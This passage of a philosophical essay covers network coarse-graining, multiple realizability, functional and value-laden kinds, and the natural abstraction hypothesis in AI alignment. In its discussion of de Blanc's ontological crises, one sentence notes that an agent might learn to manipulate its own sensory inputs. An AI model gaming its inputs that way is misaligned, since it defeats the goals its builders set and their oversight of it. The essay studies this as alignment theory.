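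Even a fully specified process may not determine the grouping. A variant called equilibrium Laplacian renormalization uses the same heat matrix as the standard Laplacian rule but ranks all pairs of nodes by K<sub>ij</sub>²/(K<sub>ii</sub>K<sub>jj</sub>) and merges from the top of the list until it reaches a chosen number of groups. In the eight-node example, when that number is three, the variant produces ABC, DE and FGH at τ = 1, 2 or 3. Box covering found the same groups, but the standard rule never produces them. On real networks, Guadagnuolo and colleagues found that the variant's scores fell at fine scales and rose at coarse ones, the reverse of what they describe for the standard rule.

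Most networks also carry more than one process. The same acquaintances pass on colds and rumors, but a rumor that people believe only after hearing it from two friends will stop where a single friendship links two communities, while a cold crosses that link easily. The groups that best predict the cold may therefore predict the rumor poorly. Each process is a fact about the population, but researchers still have to choose which one the groups should predict. Even after that choice, physicists can't yet derive the groups for most such processes, and Gabrielli and colleagues list renormalizing a process together with its network among the field's open problems.

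## Functional and social kinds compared with scale-defined variables

A rule for coarse-graining a network starts from particular nodes and links, but many of the variables people care about aren't defined by particular parts. A string of shells, a banknote and an entry in a bank's computer are all money because people accept them in payment, and a list of their atoms would not reveal what they have in common. Money is therefore a functional kind, a category whose members are grouped by what they do.

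### Money, pain and the laws of physics

In 1967 Hilary Putnam argued that pain is a functional kind. If pain were a particular state of the human brain, an octopus, whose nervous system is very different, could not feel pain. Putnam thought it more plausible that different physical states play the same role in different creatures, a possibility philosophers call multiple realizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* lists brain states in mammals, electronic states in suitably programmed computers and "green slime" states in extraterrestrials as possible cases.

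Fodor (1974) used the idea to question "reductivism", the view that every special science, such as economics or psychology, reduces to physics. Suppose that economics has a law by which events of one kind bring about events of another. Reducing it to physics would require a physical kind to match each economic kind, and a physical law to connect those physical kinds. Fodor's example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and keep the other. But people can pay by handing over shells or dollar bills, or by signing a check. A physical description that covered every payment would be an enormous list of alternatives, and Fodor doubted that any law of physics would contain such a list.

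Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, replied that if the physical states behind pain differ so much, there is little reason to expect them to obey the same laws. He compared pain with jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A geologist who tests a thousand pieces of jade, all of which happen to be jadeite, has learned nothing about nephrite. Kim concluded that multiple realizability would leave psychological kinds "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". McClamrock quotes and rejects this conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed*.

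Gresham's law is a poor law. In *Gresham's Law or Gresham's Fallacy*, Rolnick and Weber (1983) found many exceptions that earlier economists had overlooked, and no convincing explanation of why the law should hold. This supports Kim less than it seems to, because his objection predicts that a law about money should fail differently for different materials, such as silver and paper. But Rolnick and Weber's replacement is also a functional generalization, based on a coin's denomination and the cost of using it at a price other than its face value.

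### Universality as an explanation

Robert Batterman responded to Kim in *Multiple Realizability and Universality* (2000) by suggesting that multiple realizability is the same phenomenon as universality, and calls for the same type of explanation as the critical exponents that fluids and magnets share. In *Autonomy of Theories* (2017), he describes the general problem as explaining how systems that differ radically at small scales can behave almost identically at large ones.

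A reductionist can try to avoid the problem by explaining each case separately. Sober (1999) argued in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* that physics can explain whatever the special sciences explain, even if it does so differently in each case. Batterman (2014) argues in *Reduction and Multiple Realizability* that Sober's objection does not address the main issue. In *A Middle Way*, Franklin and Robertson (2022) illustrate the problem with a creature whose pain consists of the firing of "D-fibers", while human pain consists of the firing of C-fibers. Explaining each species' pain separately would leave it a coincidence that the two states have so much in common.

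In *Renormalization for Philosophers*, Butterfield and Bouatta (2014) agree that universality is essentially multiple realizability. A mixture of water and steam and a mixture of two phases of liquid helium, for example, both have a critical exponent β of about 0.35, a property defined by a pattern of behavior. But they side with Sober in holding that multiple realizability does not prevent reduction, because physicists can deduce the exponent from the microscopic theory of each fluid.

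For the comparison with money, the explanation's account of the shared features matters more than whether it counts as a reduction. Saatsi and Reutlinger (2018), in *Taking Reductionism to the Limit*, point out that physicists could already derive shared exponents before the renormalization group. The older theories predicted too much agreement, because they gave the same exponents in two dimensions as in three. The renormalization group explained why there are separate classes and showed that a system's class depends on the number of spatial dimensions, the symmetry of the order parameter and the range of the interactions. We can therefore use it to work out what would happen if one of these were different. Saatsi and Reutlinger treat the fixed point as a mathematical instrument, since no finite magnet has the infinite correlation length that a critical fixed point requires. Reutlinger (2016),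 in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, had already argued, against Batterman, that such explanations work by finding properties that the systems have in common.

This sets a demanding standard for economics. To explain a law of money in the same way, someone would have to name the few features that a shell economy shares with a banking economy, derive the law from them, and show that other differences fade. Nobody has done this for Gresham's law. Franklin and Robertson think that the renormalization group's explanation of universality can itself be explained in lower-level terms. They rely on the fact that forces between molecules make a critical system look similar at successive scales. They suggest that similar strategies may work for other cases of multiple realizability, but they don't have one for money or pain, and they call Gresham's law "hardly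 scientifically respectable".

### Being in a kind and obeying a law

Universality and functional definition both let us ignore details, but for different reasons. Physicists assign fluids and magnets to a class by their dimension, symmetry and interactions rather than by their critical exponents, then measure the exponents and find that they agree. By contrast, a thing counts as money only if people accept it in payment, so the fact that all money is accepted in payment needs no explanation. Members of a functional kind need a further explanation only when they also share behavior that the definition doesn't mention.

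In *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism*, Woodward (2023) uses a science-fiction example to show that multiple realizability is weaker than universality. In the example, everyday psychology, which explains actions by beliefs and desires, is true of human brains only when their wiring and chemistry are exactly right, and of Martians' silicon brains only under similarly exact conditions. Beliefs and desires then have two realizers, but the slightest disturbance in either brain would make the psychology false. Universality requires behavior that survives such disturbances. Real brains have some of this stability, since people keep their beliefs while individual neurons die and new connections form.

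For Woodward, whether details matter also depends on what one wants to explain. Oil and water obey the same equations of flow, but they have different viscosities and only water is good to drink. He uses this point against Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, who have long doubted that multiple realizability is common. Their paper *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (2023) describes it as the usual model for the autonomy of the special sciences. One of their test cases is an experiment in which surgeons rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but they did worse than ordinary ferrets on some fine discriminations. Polger and Shapiro take this difference as a reason to deny that the rewired and ordinary brains realize the same capacity. Woodward replies that the brains can be equivalent for coarse visual tasks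 but not for fine ones.

The ferrets also show another way that different materials can come to behave alike. Their hearing cortex developed columns of cells similar to those in an ordinary visual cortex. Growth and learning produced this shared structure, without requiring the effects of any details to fade with distance. Evolution can do the same over many generations, because natural selection acts on what a structure does. Rosenberg (2001) argues that this is why multiple realization is so widespread in biology and in every science that deals with humans. He also expects the realizers eventually to differ enough to obstruct exact laws, which brings back Kim's objection in a milder form.

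### Temperature, genes, money and pain

Three questions help separate a scale-defined variable from a functional one: whether there is a scale along which the details matter less and less, what the variable is supposed to predict, and whether the variable changes when that target changes.

Microscopic details do matter less for temperature as a system grows. A cube of argon ten nanometers wide contains about 27 atoms at ordinary pressure, and if it can exchange heat with its surroundings, its kinetic energy typically fluctuates by 16 percent. In a liter of argon, the fluctuation is about five parts in a trillion. This is ordinary averaging, without the special behavior of a critical point. In equilibrium, one can use temperature alone to predict which way heat will flow, how fast the atoms move and what color a hot object glows, so the same variable works for all these predictions. Outside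 equilibrium, the relevant temperature can depend heavily on what one wants to predict. In a fluorescent lamp, the electrons have a temperature of around 10,000 degrees while the gas is barely warm. Predicting the light requires the electron temperature, while predicting whether the tube will burn a hand requires the gas temperature.

Temperature is also multiply realizable, since both a gas and the radiation in an empty oven can have a temperature. A variable can therefore be both functional and scale-defined, and multiple realizability doesn't by itself make money or pain less objective than temperature.

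Genes are different because their tolerance of small changes comes from redundancy in the genetic code. The code has 61 three-letter words for only 20 amino acids, so many changes to a gene's sequence leave its protein unchanged. But the effect of a change does not fade over longer stretches of DNA, and a single altered letter causes sickle cell disease. What counts as the gene for a trait also depends on what a researcher wants to predict or explain. The most common genetic cause of blue eyes in Europeans is a variant inside the gene HERC2. The variant reduces the activity of a neighboring gene, OCA2, whose protein the eye needs to make brown pigment. A researcher predicting which children will have blue eyes should track the HERC2 variant, but one studying how the pigment forms needs to look at OCA2.

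A large economy averages out many individual purchases, but averaging doesn't determine which things are money. An economist might count cash and checking accounts to predict this week's spending, and add savings to predict next year's. In April 2020 the US Federal Reserve lifted its limit on how often people could make convenient withdrawals from savings accounts. It then included those accounts in M1, its narrow measure of money, which rose from under 5 trillion dollars to about 16 trillion from one month to the next. Most of the increase was money people already had. The reclassification wasn't arbitrary, because savings had become easier to spend, but it followed a change in a rule about what people may do with their deposits and required no change in the deposits' physical makeup.

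We know of no scale at which the details of pain stop mattering, and its usual signs do not always occur together. A person with a completely severed spinal cord may pull a foot away from a pinprick without feeling anything. Patients on morphine sometimes report that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. A variable chosen to predict whether someone pulls away from a pinprick would count the first case as pain, and one chosen to predict distress would miss much of the pain that the patients on morphine report. Yet it would be odd to conclude that whether someone is in pain depends on what a researcher wants to predict, since pain matters to the person who has it even if no one is studying them.

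### Cities and their boundaries

Cities look like a better candidate for universality, because their sizes provide a scale and researchers can measure exponents. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared quantities Y with city populations N and fitted them with

$$Y = Y_0 N^{\beta}.$$

An exponent β of 1 means that the quantity grows in proportion to the population. (It has no connection with the critical exponent of the same name.)

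| Quantity | β | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 1.27 | +21% |
| Total wages, US | 1.12 | +9% |
| Total housing, US | 1.00 | None |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | −11% |
| Gasoline stations, US | 0.77 | −15% |

The team found similar patterns in the United States, Germany and China. Exponents tended to be above 1 for measures of wealth and invention, near 1 for individual needs such as housing, and below 1 for infrastructure. The team attributed this to general features of social life in cities. Batterman's proposal needs results of this kind, because patents are not part of the definition of a city.

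To count a city's patents, however, you have to decide where the city ends. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Elsa Arcaute and colleagues (2015) built thousands of alternative sets of cities for England and Wales. They joined neighboring areas above a chosen population density, then added surrounding areas if at least a chosen share of their workers commuted in. Most quantities grew in proportion to population regardless of the boundaries. When the relation was not proportional, the exponent varied considerably with the boundaries. They concluded that the expected scaling laws did not hold in their data and that population alone is not enough to predict the state of a city.

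A small calculation shows why the proportional relations are safer. Take two neighboring cities of equal size that both obey the law for patents. If a new boundary joins them, their total number of patents stays the same, but the law with the same Y<sub>0</sub> predicts 21 percent more for a single city of the combined size. The law therefore cannot hold with the same constants under both boundaries. With an exponent of 1 there is no conflict. If every city merged with one equal partner, only Y<sub>0</sub> would change, but real boundaries include some suburbs and leave others out, which can change the exponent too.

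Bettencourt's side can reply that some boundaries are wrong. On this view, a city is a place where people regularly meet and work together, so one should use metropolitan areas defined by commuting, and the exponents for other boundaries are irrelevant. This defense is reasonable, but it means giving up scheme-independence. In a critical magnet, blocks of different shapes give the same exponents, so physicists don't need a theory of which block is correct. The urban exponent depends on a prior account of what a city is for, and even that account doesn't settle what share of workers must commute before a suburb belongs to the city.

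### Animals that coarse-grain their own world

The strongest case for objective variables in biology comes from systems that compute such variables themselves. Jessica Flack argues in *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism* (2017) that the members of many adaptive systems collectively compute macroscopic variables and then adjust their behavior to them. Her main example is power in groups of pigtailed macaques.

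These monkeys fight often, and the outcome of a single fight depends partly on chance. After several fights with the same opponent, a monkey that expects to lose may begin to acknowledge the other's dominance by silently baring its teeth at it in peaceful moments. This signal changes much more slowly than the results of fights, so it summarizes many of them. A monkey's power depends in turn on how many others signal to it and how consistently, so it summarizes many of these signals and isn't determined by any single pair of monkeys.

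The summary affects what the monkeys do next. A few individuals with exceptional power can break up other monkeys' fights at little risk, because the others rarely fight back. In an earlier experiment, published in 2006, Flack and her colleagues temporarily removed the monkeys that did most of this policing. The rest of the group then groomed and played with fewer partners, and their social networks became less integrated.

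This gives power a kind of objectivity that blocks of a network lack. The monkeys themselves respond to power, so a scientist who wants to predict their behavior has a reason to use it that doesn't depend on the scientist's own concerns. Researchers still have to choose a formula for calculating power from the network of signals, but they can check it against which monkeys intervene in fights and which meet resistance. The spins in a magnet respond to their neighbors and to outside fields, but they don't estimate the magnetization of the whole.

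But the monkeys average over fights because losing one can injure them. If they had no stake in the outcome, they would have no reason to signal, and there would be no power to measure. Power is therefore a fact for the scientist, but it depends on the animals' interests. It is independent of interests only if "anyone" in the definition means anyone describing the system from outside.

One could extend this account to pain. Sensory nerves signal many small injuries and threats, and the nervous system condenses these signals into a state that makes an animal guard a wound or avoid a hot surface. If that is right, pain is a variable that the organism computes for its own use, and a biologist would discover it there, as Flack discovered the structure of power. The account would explain what pain is for, but not why it hurts. It also would not settle which creatures feel pain, since a simple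 robot could compute a damage signal too.

### Kinds that react to being classified

Human groups add a complication, because people can learn how others classify them. Ian Hacking called a category of people an "interactive kind" when its members may change their behavior in response to the classification. The change can make the original description wrong, which he called a looping effect. His best-known example is multiple personality. In *Making Up People* (2006), he recounts that psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, when a typical patient had two or three personalities, and that within a decade the average was 17. Patients had learned from therapists, books and television what to expect, and therapists revised their descriptions to fit the new patients.

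By contrast, the magnetization of an Ising magnet behaves the same way whether physicists call the magnet ordered or disordered. A macaque responds to its rank in the group, but presumably not to Flack's theory of power. Some critics of Hacking object that many non-human kinds also change when people classify them, as bacteria do when doctors treat them with antibiotics. But the bacteria respond to the drug, and would respond the same way if a doctor had prescribed it by mistake, whereas a patient can respond to the diagnosis alone.

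A kind subject to looping can still be real. The patients' distress was real, and a psychiatrist could in principle study how the classification changes them and include that in the prediction. But because of looping, a social scientist can't always treat the variable as fixed while measuring it. Coarse-graining a sample of spins doesn't change the spins, whereas publishing a ranking of schools may change where parents send their children, and so change what the next ranking measures.

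### Variables that contain a value judgment

For some variables, even perfect prediction would not settle whether researchers had measured the right thing. In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), Anna Alexandrova calls an empirical hypothesis "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgment. An example is "Long commutes reduce well-being." Researchers can measure how people feel while commuting, how satisfied they are with their lives or whether they have what they need, but choosing one of these as well-being requires a judgment about what makes a life go well.

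If new parents enjoy their days less than before but find their lives more meaningful, whether parenthood raised their well-being depends on how much weight each change gets. A larger sample could not settle the weights, even if every laboratory reproduced both findings. Choosing the summary that best predicts some later outcome, such as health or income, would not settle them either, because one would then have to justify the choice of outcome.

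A similar judgment can be hidden in how a price level is calculated. Suppose a country has two households, one spending $9,000 a month and the other $1,000. Over a year, prices rise by 2 percent for what the first household buys and by 10 percent for what the second buys. If every dollar counts equally, as in most official indexes, inflation is 2.8 percent. If every household counts equally, it is 6 percent. The first figure is more useful for predicting total spending, and the second for judging how the typical household is faring. A government that uses one of them to adjust pensions is also deciding whose expenses should count for more.

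Alexandrova thinks a science of well-being can still be objective. She wants researchers to state such value judgments openly, find out whether people disagree about them, and involve the people affected by the research in settling them. A measure that survives this process reflects more than the researcher's preference, and once people have agreed on it, whether commuting lowers it is an ordinary empirical question. But the measure's objectivity comes from a fair procedure among people with a stake in the answer, and a neural network trained on samples of their behavior could not supply their agreement.

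## The argument from physics to human concepts and values

Some researchers in AI safety hope that the physics of macro-variables can help with human values. They worry that an AI system may come to describe the world in terms very different from ours, and that a goal stated in our terms would then lose its meaning.

### Goals stated in an outdated model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the result of such a change of terms an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of objects and states in its model of the world. In his example, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Its programmers then give it a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, so the old definition no longer applies.

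Stating the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs could avoid the problem, because these stay the same when the model changes. But de Blanc objects that an agent's builders care about the world outside it, and that the agent might learn to manipulate its inputs.

He suggests translating the goal by comparing the structure of the two models. A program searches for maps from the new states to the old ones and back that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. He tested this on an agent in a corridor with four positions. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten runs matched the ends with the ends and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones, so the translated goal was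 still to stand at the right end.

This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see the corridor's right end under either model. If the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the same map would give full value to the new second position and about half to the new middle position. The corridor's structure doesn't settle whether the programmer would have wanted that. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would need too much computation for large models.

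### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Translation would be easier if the concepts people use for their goals reappeared in every good model of the world. The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks many of them will. The critical essay *Abstractions are not Natural* describes his natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on the same fairly simple summaries of the world, which are useful for prediction.

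The argument starts from the same observation as RSMI, that most details of a system have no noticeable effect far away. Any learner with limited memory should therefore keep the few quantities that do. If human concepts are summaries of this kind, an AI should learn them too. And people's values seem to concern things like friends, music and food, which they describe with such concepts, and not the positions of particles. The steps have very different support:

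| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Only a few quantities carry information over long distances | Proof that what survives must take a certain form; evidence from physics that there are few such quantities |
| Observers with different models can translate certain concepts | Proof, if they make the same predictions about the same parts of the world |
| Different learners come to use these concepts | Some evidence, mostly from people and from networks trained on human data |
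| Most human concepts are of this kind | Plausible examples |
| The concepts that values depend on are of this kind | Neither proof nor direct evidence |

### The telephone theorem

Wentworth (2021), in *The Telephone Theorem*, compares the physical world to the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose that the message is a yes or a no, with equal chances, and that each player reverses it 10 percent of the time. As with the hinged coins, the first listener has 0.53 bits of information about the original. Each link multiplies the correlation with the original by 0.8, so after ten links the correlation is 0.11 and only about 0.008 bits survive. (Mathematically, this is the Ising chain with tanh K = 0.8.)

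Now suppose the message also has either one word or two, and every player gets the number of words right. That number still carries a full bit of information about the original message after ten links or ten thousand.

Information about the original can't increase from one link to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Once it has, adjacent messages contain the same information about the original. Wentworth shows that this requires a quantity that has the same value whether calculated from one message or the next. In physics, the links can be successive layers of air around a hot toaster, or successive moments in the history of a gas. For a gas in a closed box, the lasting quantities are its energy, volume and number of molecules.

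No individual copy has to be reliable. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a given length, throws away the original, then does the same with each new piece, and so on, with a random error of about a millimeter in each cut. The individual pieces drift further from the original length. But the cutting errors made in a large generation nearly cancel, so the typical error in a generation's average length is never larger than that of a single cut. Similarly, in a magnet below its critical temperature, the majority direction survives over long distances even though heat keeps flipping individual spins.

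One reader commented that the mathematics in *The Telephone Theorem* is "pretty tautological". The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish that the surviving quantities are few or simple. If molecules obeyed classical mechanics exactly, the microstate at one moment would determine every later one, and all the information would survive. Wentworth answers that molecular chaos quickly amplifies quantum uncertainty, which wipes out information about everything except the surviving quantities. This is a good answer for a gas, but it comes from the physics of gases rather than from the theorem.

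The theorem also describes only the limit of very long chains, where much of what interests people has disappeared. In still water, for example, even the slowest-fading variations in sugar concentration disappear, and eventually only the total amount of sugar remains. Puddles, meetings and friendships also last for a while and then leave few traces. To count them as natural abstractions, one has to specify how far away or how much later the information should still be useful, so the result depends on the question being asked.

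### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replace the infinite chain with two parts of the world, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. Two observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about these parts but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. Each latent must account for all the dependence between the two parts. Alice wants to be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

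They prove that she can be sure of this exactly when Λ is a "natural latent", meaning that it satisfies two conditions. The first, mediation, is that X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent given Λ. The second, redundancy, is that X<sub>1</sub> alone determines Λ, and so does X<sub>2</sub> alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately satisfies both. One can estimate it from any sizable portion of the gas, and given the temperature, the molecules in one portion are nearly independent of those in a distant one.

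The conditions are sufficient because, if each part determines Λ, then Λ is information the parts share. Bob's latent has to account for everything they share, so it must determine Λ. The conditions are also necessary, because Bob could use X<sub>1</sub> as his latent. This is allowed because X<sub>1</sub>, once known, has no remaining uncertainty that could depend on X<sub>2</sub>. Alice's guarantee then requires that X<sub>1</sub> determine Λ, and the same argument applies to X<sub>2</sub>. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each can translate the other's exactly.

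The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell imagine a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, tossed in two batches of 1,000. Alice's variable is whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always reveals this too, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, mostly from coins that are almost fair. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows only the coin's bias can determine Alice's variable with an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

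Natural latents do not always exist. Two coins that agree nine times out of ten have no exact natural latent, because they depend on each other but neither determines any fact about the other. Magnetization has the same problem at the critical point, where distant regions share too little information for one to reliably indicate the other's majority direction. Well below the critical temperature, each region does reliably indicate the other's majority direction, and that direction is close to a natural latent. The theorem therefore applies better to an ordinary cold magnet than to the critical magnets for which physicists most need the renormalization group.

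Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same two parts. A physicist who describes an Ising magnet by its spins and one who uses the dual spins would divide it differently. Even a simple change of description can matter. If two skaters are holding hands, you can tell roughly where the pair is on the rink from the position of either one. Their midpoint and the distance between them describe the pair just as completely, but only the midpoint gives their location, so that information is no longer redundant.

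A defender can reply that physical influences travel through space, which is a reason to divide the world into compact regions rather than arbitrary mixtures of distant variables. This is convincing for a gas, although physicists also often use centers of mass, which can average the positions of distant particles. It is less clear what the compact regions would be in an economy or a mind.

The theorem guarantees that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but not that anyone could find the translation or carry it out in practice. In public-key encryption, for example, the coded message determines the original, but a reader without the private key has no practical way to recover it.

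### Whether pressure depends on the observer

In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (2024), Martín Soto objects to Wentworth that pressure is useful only because we care about large-scale behavior. Someone who cared about the exact position of one molecule would need a different variable.

Wentworth replies that pressure, temperature and volume would still be the right summary for that person. Because the gas is chaotic, these three variables predict where the molecule will be much later as well as any realistic measurement of the gas now could. If someone wants to know a digit many decimal places into the molecule's position, no summary helps.

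This reply shows that the three variables are enough, but not that the person needs all of them. In a uniform gas in equilibrium, the molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, so the person needs only the box's shape and size, not the pressure. The reply also depends on the delay, because an air molecule collides with another every fraction of a nanosecond, and for predictions over shorter times its present position and velocity matter most.

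Later in the exchange, Wentworth says that observers can't freely choose which variables to track, because their senses limit what they can distinguish. Soto infers that natural abstractions depend on the observer's senses, and Wentworth agrees. Their view is close to that of Bény and Osborne, who defined relevance by what a blurred measurement can detect.

Wentworth still expects capable observers to converge. People can't see infrared light, but they can build a thermal camera. Broad knowledge is also useful for some goals. For example, if the players of a game learn only late what counts as winning, they do best to start by gathering resources and information that would help with many possible goals. An agent with such goals would learn many abstractions and could pick up others when it needed them. Soto finds this plausible but would like more quantitative arguments. They end up with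 a claim about what general-purpose learners can eventually understand, which is weaker than saying that the gas alone determines which variables matter.

### Evidence that learners converge

Wentworth and Lorell cite several signs that different learners converge on similar concepts. Children learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what a new word might refer to. Neural networks contain features that people can interpret, and engineers can sometimes combine parts of separately trained networks. The theorems only suggest that learners will converge. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the dependence between two parts of the world, so a learner with limited capacity has a reason to use it.

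The learners are not very independent, which weakens all of this evidence. Children have similar brains and learn from the same adults. Most neural networks train on text people wrote and pictures people took, usually of objects they found interesting. Adding satellite images and medical scans makes the data more varied, but people still chose the instruments and what to record. Similar networks could learn similar concepts from such data even if a learner with very different senses would not. A stronger test would compare learners whose data come from different scales and instruments.

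Even thermodynamics, the usual model for such arguments, involves choices about coarse-graining, as in Jaynes's example of the two kinds of argon. Wentworth could fairly answer that chemists who disagreed about the argon's entropy would still agree about its temperature and pressure. So temperature and pressure are better examples of convergence than entropy.

Physicists who want to apply renormalization to neural networks are cautious about the comparison with physical systems. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* suggests that the choice of scale will matter more in neural networks, because in physical systems many notions of scale lead to the same renormalized theory. In a language model, for example, one could order features by the length of text they track or by the strength of patterns in the network's activity, and the two orders may differ.

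The same paper discusses sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activity into interpretable features. When researchers allow more features, a single "scientist" feature may split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The network therefore contains usable concepts at several levels of detail, and someone who wants to state a goal using these concepts still has to choose a level.

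### From shared concepts to values

Even if all capable learners shared our concepts of trees, temperature and people, they would not have to share our values. A firefighter and an arsonist, for example, can have the same concept of fire. The hypothesis offers a way to state a human goal in an AI's terms, which an ontological crisis requires, but making the AI pursue that goal is a separate problem.

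The goal also has to use concepts that translate, and it is doubtful that values do. How much information about something is available at a distance is a poor guide to how much it matters morally. During surgery, a patient who has received a muscle relaxant but too little anesthetic may be awake and in pain, yet unable to move or speak. If a drug also prevents the patient from remembering the pain, it may leave very few traces. The pain would be just as bad for the patient even if it were hard to detect from across the room or a year later.

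The theorem about natural latents has a different limitation for concepts that contain a value judgment, such as well-being. Alice and Bob might agree on every prediction about new parents but still weigh enjoyment and meaning differently. Their weights don't explain any dependence between observations of the parents, so the theorem gives no reason for Alice and Bob to agree on the weights.

The best reply is that people's value judgments are part of the world. An AI that observed how millions of people use the word "well-being" could learn what their judgments have in common, as it might learn the bias of a coin from many tosses. This could work well where people largely agree, but where they disagree, no one person's judgments reveal a common standard, and redundancy fails. Even if it succeeded, the AI would have learned a concept that, like power among macaques, exists only because those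 involved have interests.

New technology can also break a concept that used to satisfy redundancy. De Blanc remarks that people face ontological crises too, and the medical definition of death is a good example. For most of history, breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped within minutes of one another, so the permanent loss of one reliably indicated the loss of the others. Mechanical ventilators then allowed a heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat such patients as dead. Its reasons included the burden of continued treatment and disputes over obtaining organs for transplantation. Doctors still had to decide which of the old signs mattered, however precisely they could measure the patients' hearts and brains.
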